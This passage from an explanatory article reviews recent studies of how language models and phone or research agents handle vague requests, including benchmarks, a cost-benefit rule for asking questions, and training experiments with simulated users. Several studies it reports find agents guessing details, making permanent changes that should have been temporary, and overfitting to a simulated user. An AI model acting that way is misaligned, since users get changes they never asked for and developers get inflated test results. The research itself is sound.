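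The effect is smaller in newer models but persists. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39 to 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31 percent for the models it tested before any extra training.

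*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) attributes performance losses in models that look up documents before answering to two problems. Some models did worse as soon as the question was reworded as a set of conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them over several messages. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so the loss isn't inevitable when a task arrives in pieces.

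### What if the user never states the requirement?

Hidden constraints are harder, because no later message will supply them. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested this with 49 short programming problems. They removed some requirements from each description and gave the model the rest, along with one visible test the program had to pass. Further tests checked the removed requirements.

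Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the visible test in 5.7 percent of its attempts. Of the programs that passed it, 42.9 percent broke the first hidden requirement. GPT-4.1's figures were similar, at 7.3 and 44.1 percent. It would be easy to conclude that models ignore what programmers want about two times in five, but the examples show why this is too strong:

| What the model read | Hidden requirement | Result |
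|---|---|---|
| Return the prime factors of a number | List them in ascending order | Always met |
| Return the unique elements in a list | Sort them in ascending order | Never met |
| Sort a list of numbers | Use descending order if the first and last numbers add up to an even number | Never met |
| Swap the case of each letter | If the text contains no letters, reverse it | Never met |

The usual way of finding prime factors produces them in ascending order, so a program can meet that requirement by accident. A programmer might guess that the unique elements should be sorted. But nobody would guess the last two rules, and it would be strange for a model to add them unprompted. The failure rate therefore includes both poor inferences and failures to meet requirements that no reader could infer. Haing and colleagues note that the requirements reflect one person's idea of what each programmer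 intended.

The failures were consistent. For 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet 4.6, either all the programs that passed the visible test met the hidden requirements or none did. Running the model again and comparing the answers would therefore seldom reveal a bad assumption, but a short note such as "I've kept the original order" would reveal it immediately.

In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, the agent can discover what the request leaves out. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. Ordinary stereo sends different sound to each ear, and this user's settings also send most of the volume to one side. A good assistant would use the phone's settings to combine the two channels and centre the balance.

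Sixteen models attempted 205 such scenarios. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5 percent. Many failures were partial, since GPT-5.2-pro met about 73 percent of the individual requirements. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7 percent.

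Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some but not all of the requirements. Often the agent acted without checking the calendar or current settings. In other cases, it turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or made a permanent change that should have been temporary.

These pass rates are weak evidence of how often assistants fail in everyday use. The scenarios were revised to make models fail, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. That was fair because the phone contained everything they needed, but it means the results don't show whether the agents would ask when they had to.

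### Do agents ask when they need to?

Models usually don't work out what the user means, according to *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark simulates an iPhone with 26 apps and an invented owner, whose history contains 3,051 events. Agents read this history and then had to carry out 130 requests that left out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." Past reservations show which restaurant the owner means. The time and the number of guests aren't in the history, so the agent has to ask a simulated owner, who answers questions but volunteers nothing.

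Claude Opus 5 was the best of the seven agents:

| What Claude Opus 5 had to do | Success |
|---|---|
| Carry out the required actions | 91.6% |
| Get details right that the history contains | 76.3% |
| Get details right that only the owner knows | 51.3% |
| Get the whole task right | 47.7% |

Opus 5 could operate the apps well enough to make a booking, but the booking was often wrong for this owner. By asking questions, it obtained 44 percent of the details only the owner knew, and it presumably guessed some of the others correctly. The other six agents obtained between 11 and 26 percent. About a third of the details Opus 5 asked for were ones it didn't need, already had, or could have found in the history.

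Ning and colleagues read through failed attempts by two of the agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. In some, the agent noticed that a detail was missing but guessed anyway. Qwen often raised the possibility of asking the owner in its reasoning, then guessed. In others, the agent never treated the detail as a choice. For example, when asked to book a round trip without being given dates, one agent accepted the dates that the app had filled in.

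Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the owner's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to ask more reliably when they meet an obstacle than when the request leaves out a detail they can fill in however they like.

A longer history helped agents infer preferences, but it also led them to ask fewer useful questions. Qwen's questions obtained 34 percent of the details that only the owner knew when it had no history, but 21 percent when it had the full history, even though the history contained none of these details. If other assistants respond the same way, a longer memory could make them overconfident about what a user wants this time.

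Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, also tend to proceed without asking for clarification. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began with two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. They found 176 cases in which the researcher's final question included information missing from the first version. Of the first versions, 45 percent lacked limits of time, place or subject, 37 percent lacked precise terms, and 33 percent lacked preferences about the answer. The researchers may not have had all of this information in mind when they first asked, since they could have learned the right term from the agent's first report.

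Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. For example, they deleted "during the COVID-19 pandemic" from a question about home delivery of HIV drugs and replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers" in another. Three agents, one based on GPT-5.4, answered the complete and incomplete versions.

The reports on incomplete questions met fewer of the complete question's requirements, especially when limits or precise terms were missing. This is partly inevitable because a good report on home delivery in general will spend less space on the pandemic. More worryingly, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly. A reader who checks the sources could therefore conclude that a report is reliable without noticing that it answers a different question.

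In most cases, the agents showed no sign of noticing a gap in the request. When they noticed one, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the most serious gaps, which would make those reports worse whether or not they stated an assumption. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see if it is wrong and correct it.

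### What do developers want their models to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that a model should serve the user's purpose as well as follow the user's words. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Under it, instructions are normally the best evidence of what people want, and the model should use judgment where the instructions don't make that clear.

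Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to meet the user's unstated standards, which it calls "background desiderata." By either company's principles, a model fails if it accepts whatever travel dates an app suggests, even though doing so doesn't contradict anything the user typed.

Principles this general don't settle how confident a model should be before it acts. That depends on what a mistake would cost.

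### When is a question worth asking?

If the answer would settle the matter, the rule of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, measured in time, is to ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*,

where *p* is the chance that the model's guess is right, *L* the time the user loses if it is wrong, and *q* the time it takes to answer a question.

Suppose a question takes half a minute to read and answer. The other figures below are invented too.

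| Missing detail | Chance of guessing right | Time lost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How formal a letter should be | 80% | 1 minute | 0.2 minutes | No |
| How many people are coming to dinner | 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Whether an old folder is safe to delete | 99% | 10 hours | 6 minutes | Yes |

The model should ask about the folder even though its guess is almost certainly right, and should guess the tone of the letter even though it will be wrong one time in five. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever you're less than 90 percent sure" would get both wrong.

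In the phone experiment, Ning and colleagues added a step in which the agent had to look for missing information and question the owner before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 then completed 53.8 percent of the tasks, up from 39.2 percent. It obtained 85 percent of the details that only the owner knew by asking, up from 26 percent, but the share of its requests to the owner that were necessary fell from 60 to 43 percent.

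These figures give a rough price for each extra success. A task had 0.89 details, on average, that only the owner knew. The number of details the agent asked for per task is therefore

0.89 × share obtained / share of requests that were necessary.

This works out to about 0.38 details per task without the extra step and 1.78 with it. Over 100 tasks, the owner would have to supply about 140 more details and get about 15 more tasks done correctly. The extra step is worthwhile if the burden of supplying a detail is less than a tenth of the value of a completed task. If a task saves ten minutes, each detail has to take less than about one minute. For Qwen3.8-27B, the limit is slightly higher, at about an eighth.

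Most people can type "four people, at eight" in much less than a minute, so on these figures the extra questions look worthwhile. The calculation counts a wrong booking and no booking as equally worthless, so the case for asking is stronger if a wrong booking is actually worse. The case is weaker if people find questions more annoying than the time needed to answer them suggests. The experiment can't measure how many questions real people would put up with, because a simulated owner never gets tired of answering or gives up on the assistant.

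Much of the burden is avoidable. Without unnecessary requests, Sonnet 5 would have needed about 0.76 requests per task to obtain the same 85 percent of details, less than half as many as it made.

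## Does training on more realistic requests change the model?

Training on more realistic user messages can improve a model, but the best experiment doesn't show that vague requests cause the improvement. In that experiment, people preferred a small assistant trained using a simulator that had learned from real users' messages over one trained using an ordinary role-playing model in 57 percent of comparisons. But the two simulators differed in many ways, and the role-playing one was already instructed to be vague.

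There is also a rival explanation for why chatbots guess when they should ask. If it is right, adding vague requests to the training data would help little by itself.

### Could the reward be the problem?

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a chat model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers to the same message, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Herlihy and colleagues suggest two ways this could teach a model to answer immediately.

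Raters judge a single reply, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has answered it. An immediate attempt at the task may look more helpful, even if it is wrong or too long. Raters also didn't write the requests, so they may misjudge what the user wanted, or prefer a long answer that covers every possibility because they don't have to use it.

As before, *θ* is the user's goal and *q* is the request. Let *a* be the assistant's first reply and *U* the value of the result to the user. Raters who see one reply can at best reward *U*(*θ*, *q*, *a*), but the user cares about *U* for the whole conversation. The two can differ a lot. In the invented cover letter example, the assistant's best guess at what "Improve this" means is right 40 percent of the time, and a correct letter is worth 1, or 0.90 if the user had to answer a question first.

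| First reply | Value of that reply alone | Value of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the letter at once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask what to improve | −0.10 | 0.90 |

A model trained on the middle column learns to guess, and more requests like "Improve this" would only make it guess more. Instruction tuning can also teach a model to guess, even without any reward, if every vague request in the data is paired with a finished answer.

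Herlihy and colleagues suggested the reward and a shortage of vague requests as possible causes, but didn't test either. They showed that GPT-4 could handle incomplete requests better without retraining. They gave it a system message, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, telling it to ask about important details only if the user hadn't supplied them. In simulated requests for recommendations, GPT-4 then asked questions when a request was very incomplete and mostly answered directly when it was complete. Its recommendations for the incomplete requests improved.

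GPT-4 evidently had some of the necessary skill but didn't use it by default. A reward that discourages questions would produce that default, but a shortage of vague requests in training could too. The new instruction also made GPT-4 ask too many questions, often more than three at once, and the simulated user answered them all.

### Instruction tuning improved implicature in early models

Early models understood implied meanings better after instruction tuning than before, which suggests that instruction data didn't damage this ability. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* with 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and Juan replies, "I have to work." The model had to decide whether the reply meant yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

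| Training after learning to predict text | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–61% | 53–69% |
| Conversations | 53% | 53% |
| Instruction tuning, one instruction per dataset | 56–61% | 47–62% |
| Instruction tuning, a separate instruction per example | 60–82% | 74–82% |

Each range covers the best model from each family that Ruis and colleagues tested. People averaged 86 percent.

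Most models did much better when they were tuned on data in which each example had its own instruction. Models tuned on datasets that used a single instruction throughout, such as a standard wording for every translation exercise, did little better than models with no instruction tuning. GPT-4 scored highest, reaching human level when it also reasoned step by step. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

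Cohere's models allow a closer comparison because the company had a base model and an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The base model scored 59 percent without examples and 65 percent with five, while the instruction-tuned model rose from 60 to 75 percent. In this case, instruction tuning mainly helped the model learn from the examples.

These results count against the claim that instruction data generally harm pragmatic skill. They don't show whether more realistic requests would have helped more, because the comparison is with models that had no instruction tuning. The companies hadn't published exactly how they trained the best models, which also differed in size and original training. The test covers replies to yes-or-no questions, and a model could do well on it and still miss the point of a pasted letter.

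Training on conversations wasn't enough either. BlenderBot, the only model trained this way, scored close to chance. It was much smaller than most of the others, so this is weak evidence that conversational data don't automatically teach a model what people mean.

### Changing only the simulated user

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* comes closest to a causal test. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user each copy interacted with during training.

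Each practice conversation contained up to five user messages. Two judging models scored it from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judges had a summary of the user's goal but the assistant didn't, so training rewarded the assistant for finding out what the user wanted or guessing it well.

The researchers tested the results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 WildChat conversations that they kept out of training. The assistant wrote the final reply in each conversation, and three other models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements.

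| Simulated user | Opening request | Later messages | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original assistant) | | | 51.1% |
| Role-player | Written by the role-player | Written by the role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | From WildChat | Written by the role-player | 56.6% |
| The same, with varied personas | From WildChat | Written by the role-player | 57.7% |
| Simulator trained on real users | From WildChat | Written by the trained simulator | 61.5% |

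Replacing the role-player's openings with real ones raised the score by 3.0 points. Making the later messages more realistic as well raised it by another 4.9. Real openings therefore account for 38 percent of the 7.9-point gain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an even smaller assistant, real openings accounted for 1.7 of 6.8 points, or 25 percent. Datasets of single exchanges contain only opening requests, so only the smaller gain, from real openings, applies to them.

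The role-player had instructions to make "vague or incomplete demands" early on and let the assistant ask for details, so its openings may have been vaguer than the real ones. It had the same goals as the real users, which rules out a simple difference in topics, but it knew those goals only from a short summary and couldn't paste in a whole letter the way a real user could. Real openings may have helped by supplying more information.

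The results with personas suggest that signs of haste in user messages aren't enough to improve the assistant. Some personas called for the role-player to be impatient and complain that an answer was "too long", and others called for frequent typing errors. In direct comparisons on WildBench, the assistant trained with these personas beat the one trained without them 51 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

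A larger role-player didn't clearly help either, but when the simulator was trained on real users, increasing its size from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's score from 60.7 to 64.8 percent.

### What people preferred

The researchers then had 283 paid participants write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five messages.

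| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the real-user simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the real-user simulator, against the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

A 57.3 percent win rate is a moderate advantage, about 15 more wins than losses in every 100 comparisons. Training with the role-player produced no detectable benefit for people, but it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the role-player was also the test user. The assistant had learned to perform well with the role-player in particular, so a developer who tested it only that way would have greatly overestimated how much the training helped people.

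The study with people can't isolate the effect of real openings, because it didn't include the assistant trained on real openings and role-played follow-ups. Participants also chose their goals from a list and answered questions about details such as the intended audience before they began, which may have made their requests more complete than usual.

The intervals account for variation between test conversations, but the researchers trained each version of the assistant only once, and another training run might have produced a somewhat different assistant. The ranking on WildBench was the same for the smaller assistant, which is reassuring. Both assistants were far smaller than today's leading models, and all the data were in English.

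On WildBench, the real-user simulator had its largest advantages over the role-player, 10 to 13 points, in creative writing, role-playing and editing. It made no clear difference to mathematics or coding. Participants often described the better assistant's writing as more personal and natural. The researchers don't report whether that assistant asked better questions or inferred more of what users had left out, so part of the gain may come from style.

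### Requests or reward?

The same experiment provides some evidence about the reward explanation. The researchers trained another copy of the assistant on real WildChat conversations, without a simulator, and scored each reply separately, which is the kind of short-sighted reward that Herlihy and colleagues blame.

| User messages in training | What the judges scored | WildBench requirements met | Score with a new simulated user |
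|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | Whole conversation | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-played after a real opening, with personas | Whole conversation | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Real | One reply | 61.0% | 80.9 |
| Real opening, then the trained simulator | Whole conversation | 61.5% | 82.8 |

The new simulated user in the last column was trained on later WildChat conversations with different chatbots. The judges' scores in that column are out of 100.

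Real messages with single-reply scoring beat role-played messages with whole-conversation scoring on both tests. Combining whole-conversation scoring with the trained simulator added only 0.5 points on WildBench and 1.9 points on the test with the new user. In this experiment, how realistic the messages were seems to have mattered more than how much of the conversation the judges scored.

This is evidence against the reward being the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule the reward out. WildBench gives no credit for a question that leads to a better answer later. The judges also saw the user's goal even when they scored a single reply, so the experiment didn't test what happens when raters have to guess what the user wanted. A full comparison of the two explanations would also require training an assistant on role-played messages with single-reply scoring, which the researchers didn't do.

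### Real and synthetic requests on common benchmarks

Comparisons of whole datasets seem to contradict each other. Xu and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 8B, on several public datasets. Their Magpie data, in which a chat model wrote the requests without being given a topic, outperformed WildChat on the common benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

The results in *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) seem to support training on real requests. Feuer and Hegde built a training mix called Re-Wild from about 367,000 examples. Two thirds were WildChat conversations with new replies, and the rest were knowledge questions and algebra problems. A model trained on Re-Wild had a higher average over nine benchmarks than one trained on the Tulu 3 mix, which has about two and a half times as many examples. It also beat models trained on Magpie and UltraChat.

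The replies probably explain most of the contradiction. WildChat's original replies came mainly from GPT-3.5, while Magpie's came from the newer Llama 3. For Re-Wild, Feuer and Hegde replaced the old replies with ones from Qwen2.5-72B. When they used WildChat requests throughout and changed only the model that wrote the replies, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 13 to 41. With an effect that large, neither comparison can show which requests were better. Tulu 3 also contains some WildChat requests, so Re-Wild's win over it doesn't show that real requests are better than purely synthetic ones.

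A fair test would match the tasks in both sets of requests and use the same model to answer them. Feuer and Hegde kept the requests the same and changed the replies, while in Xu and colleagues' comparison the requests and replies both changed.

Their results also show how replies could cancel the benefit of realistic requests. The trained models closely copied the formatting of their teachers, the models that wrote the replies they were trained on. On average, the two trained models used features such as headings and bold text 0.91 and 1.05 times as often as their respective teachers, even though one trained model used them 2.6 times as often as the other. If formatting carries over this well, the habit of answering immediately may carry over too.

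Re-Wild has another problem for teaching models to ask clarifying questions, because it keeps the later messages that users originally typed to ChatGPT. If the new reply to "Improve this" asks which job the letter is for, the user's next message probably won't answer the question, because it was written in response to a different reply. A model trained on such data could learn that asking questions is pointless.

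### What the benchmarks can show about vague requests

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judging model to compare replies to fixed requests. If a user requests a cover letter, and one assistant asks about the job while the other writes a complete letter, the comparison includes that letter but not the better one that the question might have led to. Arena-Hard's bias towards specific prompts adds to the problem.

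WildBench uses real conversations and can show whether an assistant uses what the user said earlier. Its requirements can also cover things the user never stated. But whoever writes the requirements has to infer the user's goal, so a high score shows that the assistant inferred the same goal, which may not be what the user meant.

An average can also hide an improvement. Suppose 10 percent of a benchmark's requests are vague. New training data raises the score on those by 20 points and lowers it on the other 90 percent by 3 points. The average then changes by

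0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 3 = −0.7 points.

A developer who looked only at the average would reject the new data, even if the model had become much better at vague requests. The average could also rise while the model got worse at them.

### Ways to add incomplete requests

The simplest way to make an incomplete request is to delete a detail from a complete one. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, did this for assistants that use online tools. GPT-4o wrote 575 complete requests, and the researchers removed information that the tools needed. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" They made more than one incomplete version of some requests by removing different details, which brought the total to 599.

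The researchers know exactly what is missing from each request, but the six models they tested still completed 13 to 33 percent of the incomplete requests after indicating that they had enough information. Some may have guessed correctly. The grader, another copy of GPT-4o, may also have accepted answers that fitted the shortened request, such as the weather in some other city. Either way, the deletion hadn't made those requests impossible by the benchmark's own standard.

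Requests made vague by deleting details also lack the context that leads people to leave those details out. Someone who asks a phone about the weather reasonably expects it to know where they are. A model trained to reply "Which city?" would be right to do so on a website with no location data, but the same reply would be annoying on a phone.

Another method is to have people write the requests. For *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote conversations with assistants that look up documents, and ended some of them with a deliberately unclear question. They also added such questions to the end of existing conversations. The wording is human, but the annotators were being unclear on purpose, while a real user may be saving effort or forgetting a detail.

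The replies in this benchmark may be more useful to developers than the requests. They depend on how many plausible meanings a question has:

- **Two or three:** list the options and briefly answer each.
- **Four to eight:** list the options without explaining them.
- **Many:** ask the user directly what they mean.

Each reply also asks for more information, so if a cover letter could be for either of two jobs, the assistant could suggest a change for each and ask which job it's for. This is more flexible than answering every vague request with only a question. The models that Rosenthal and colleagues tested consistently did badly on the unclear questions, even though they were instructed to say when they needed clarification. Instructions alone don't always produce this behaviour, so training may still be necessary.

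Developers can also generate requests with a model trained on real users' messages, such as UserLM-8b or the simulator from the training experiment. This kind of model can learn what users commonly leave out without anyone having to list it. But it may become less realistic as the assistant improves, because the assistant's new replies will differ from those in its training logs. This is a particular problem for clarifying questions, because Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask them, so the logs contain few examples of users answering them.

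### When a missing detail isn't missing

A fourth method splits a complete task into details and reveals one per message, as in the snowball problem. Each conversation then contains several incomplete requests, followed by a complete one. To label the requests, someone has to decide which details are essential.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) audited such labels in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They generated 504 conversations about math problems, short programs and sentences based on data, and used a rule that labelled each conversation underspecified until the user had revealed every detail listed as essential. Eight of the researchers then checked the labels and flagged a problem in 27 percent of their verdicts on math, 23 percent of those on programs and 0.4 percent of those on data sentences.

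Most of the flags were for details that were labeled essential but only confirmed what anyone would assume. Suppose a user wants a function that adds up a list of prices, and the last detail is that the list contains numbers. The task would be labeled impossible until the user mentions this, although any programmer would start without being told.

Kamiński and colleagues had a different model shorten the lists of essential details under fixed rules. They also removed 81 conversations, leaving 423. Those removed included 58 math problems in which the user didn't ask the question until the final message. The audit wasn't independent, because the researchers checked their own data. They also saw the existing label as they judged each conversation, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

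The low rate for data sentences suggests that the method works best when the required details are explicit. If the task is to write a sentence giving a restaurant's name, price and location, all three are clearly necessary. A request to improve a letter doesn't list the required details, so the labels would probably be worse.

A model trained to ask a question at every "incomplete" point in faulty data would learn to ask about defaults. Other results from Kamiński and colleagues show why this matters. They controlled when each of four models asked a question, without retraining the models, and a simulated user answered from the details it hadn't yet revealed.

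| Share of tasks completed | Qwen3.5 | Granite | Gemma | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Questions at random moments | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Questions only while essential details are missing | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| No questions, but all messages repeated before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |

Badly timed questions reduced success for every model. Well-timed questions helped three of the four models, but Qwen still did worse than with no intervention. Repeating the user's messages before the final answer helped all four. These models had trouble using information they already had, and learning to ask for more wouldn't solve that.

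### Training on clarifying questions

A training example that stops after a vague request and a clarifying question teaches a model to ask, but not what to do with the user's reply. A more useful example would also include the reply and the finished task. The data would also need vague requests that the assistant should answer directly.

Researchers have tried to teach models to ask clarifying questions through simulated conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* cites two examples from 2024, *STaR-GATE* and Zhang, Knox and Choi's *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. Modelling future turns directly addresses the problem with single-reply ratings, because the rating of a question can reflect the answer it leads to.

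The quality of the simulated user still matters. Most work that trains assistants this way uses models to play the user, and a model given a written goal can answer almost any question about it. A real applicant may not know the word limit, may ignore the question, or may reply "just make it better". An assistant trained only with cooperative role-players could learn to ask questions that real users can't or won't answer. The assistant in the training experiment similarly improved with its role-player but not with people.
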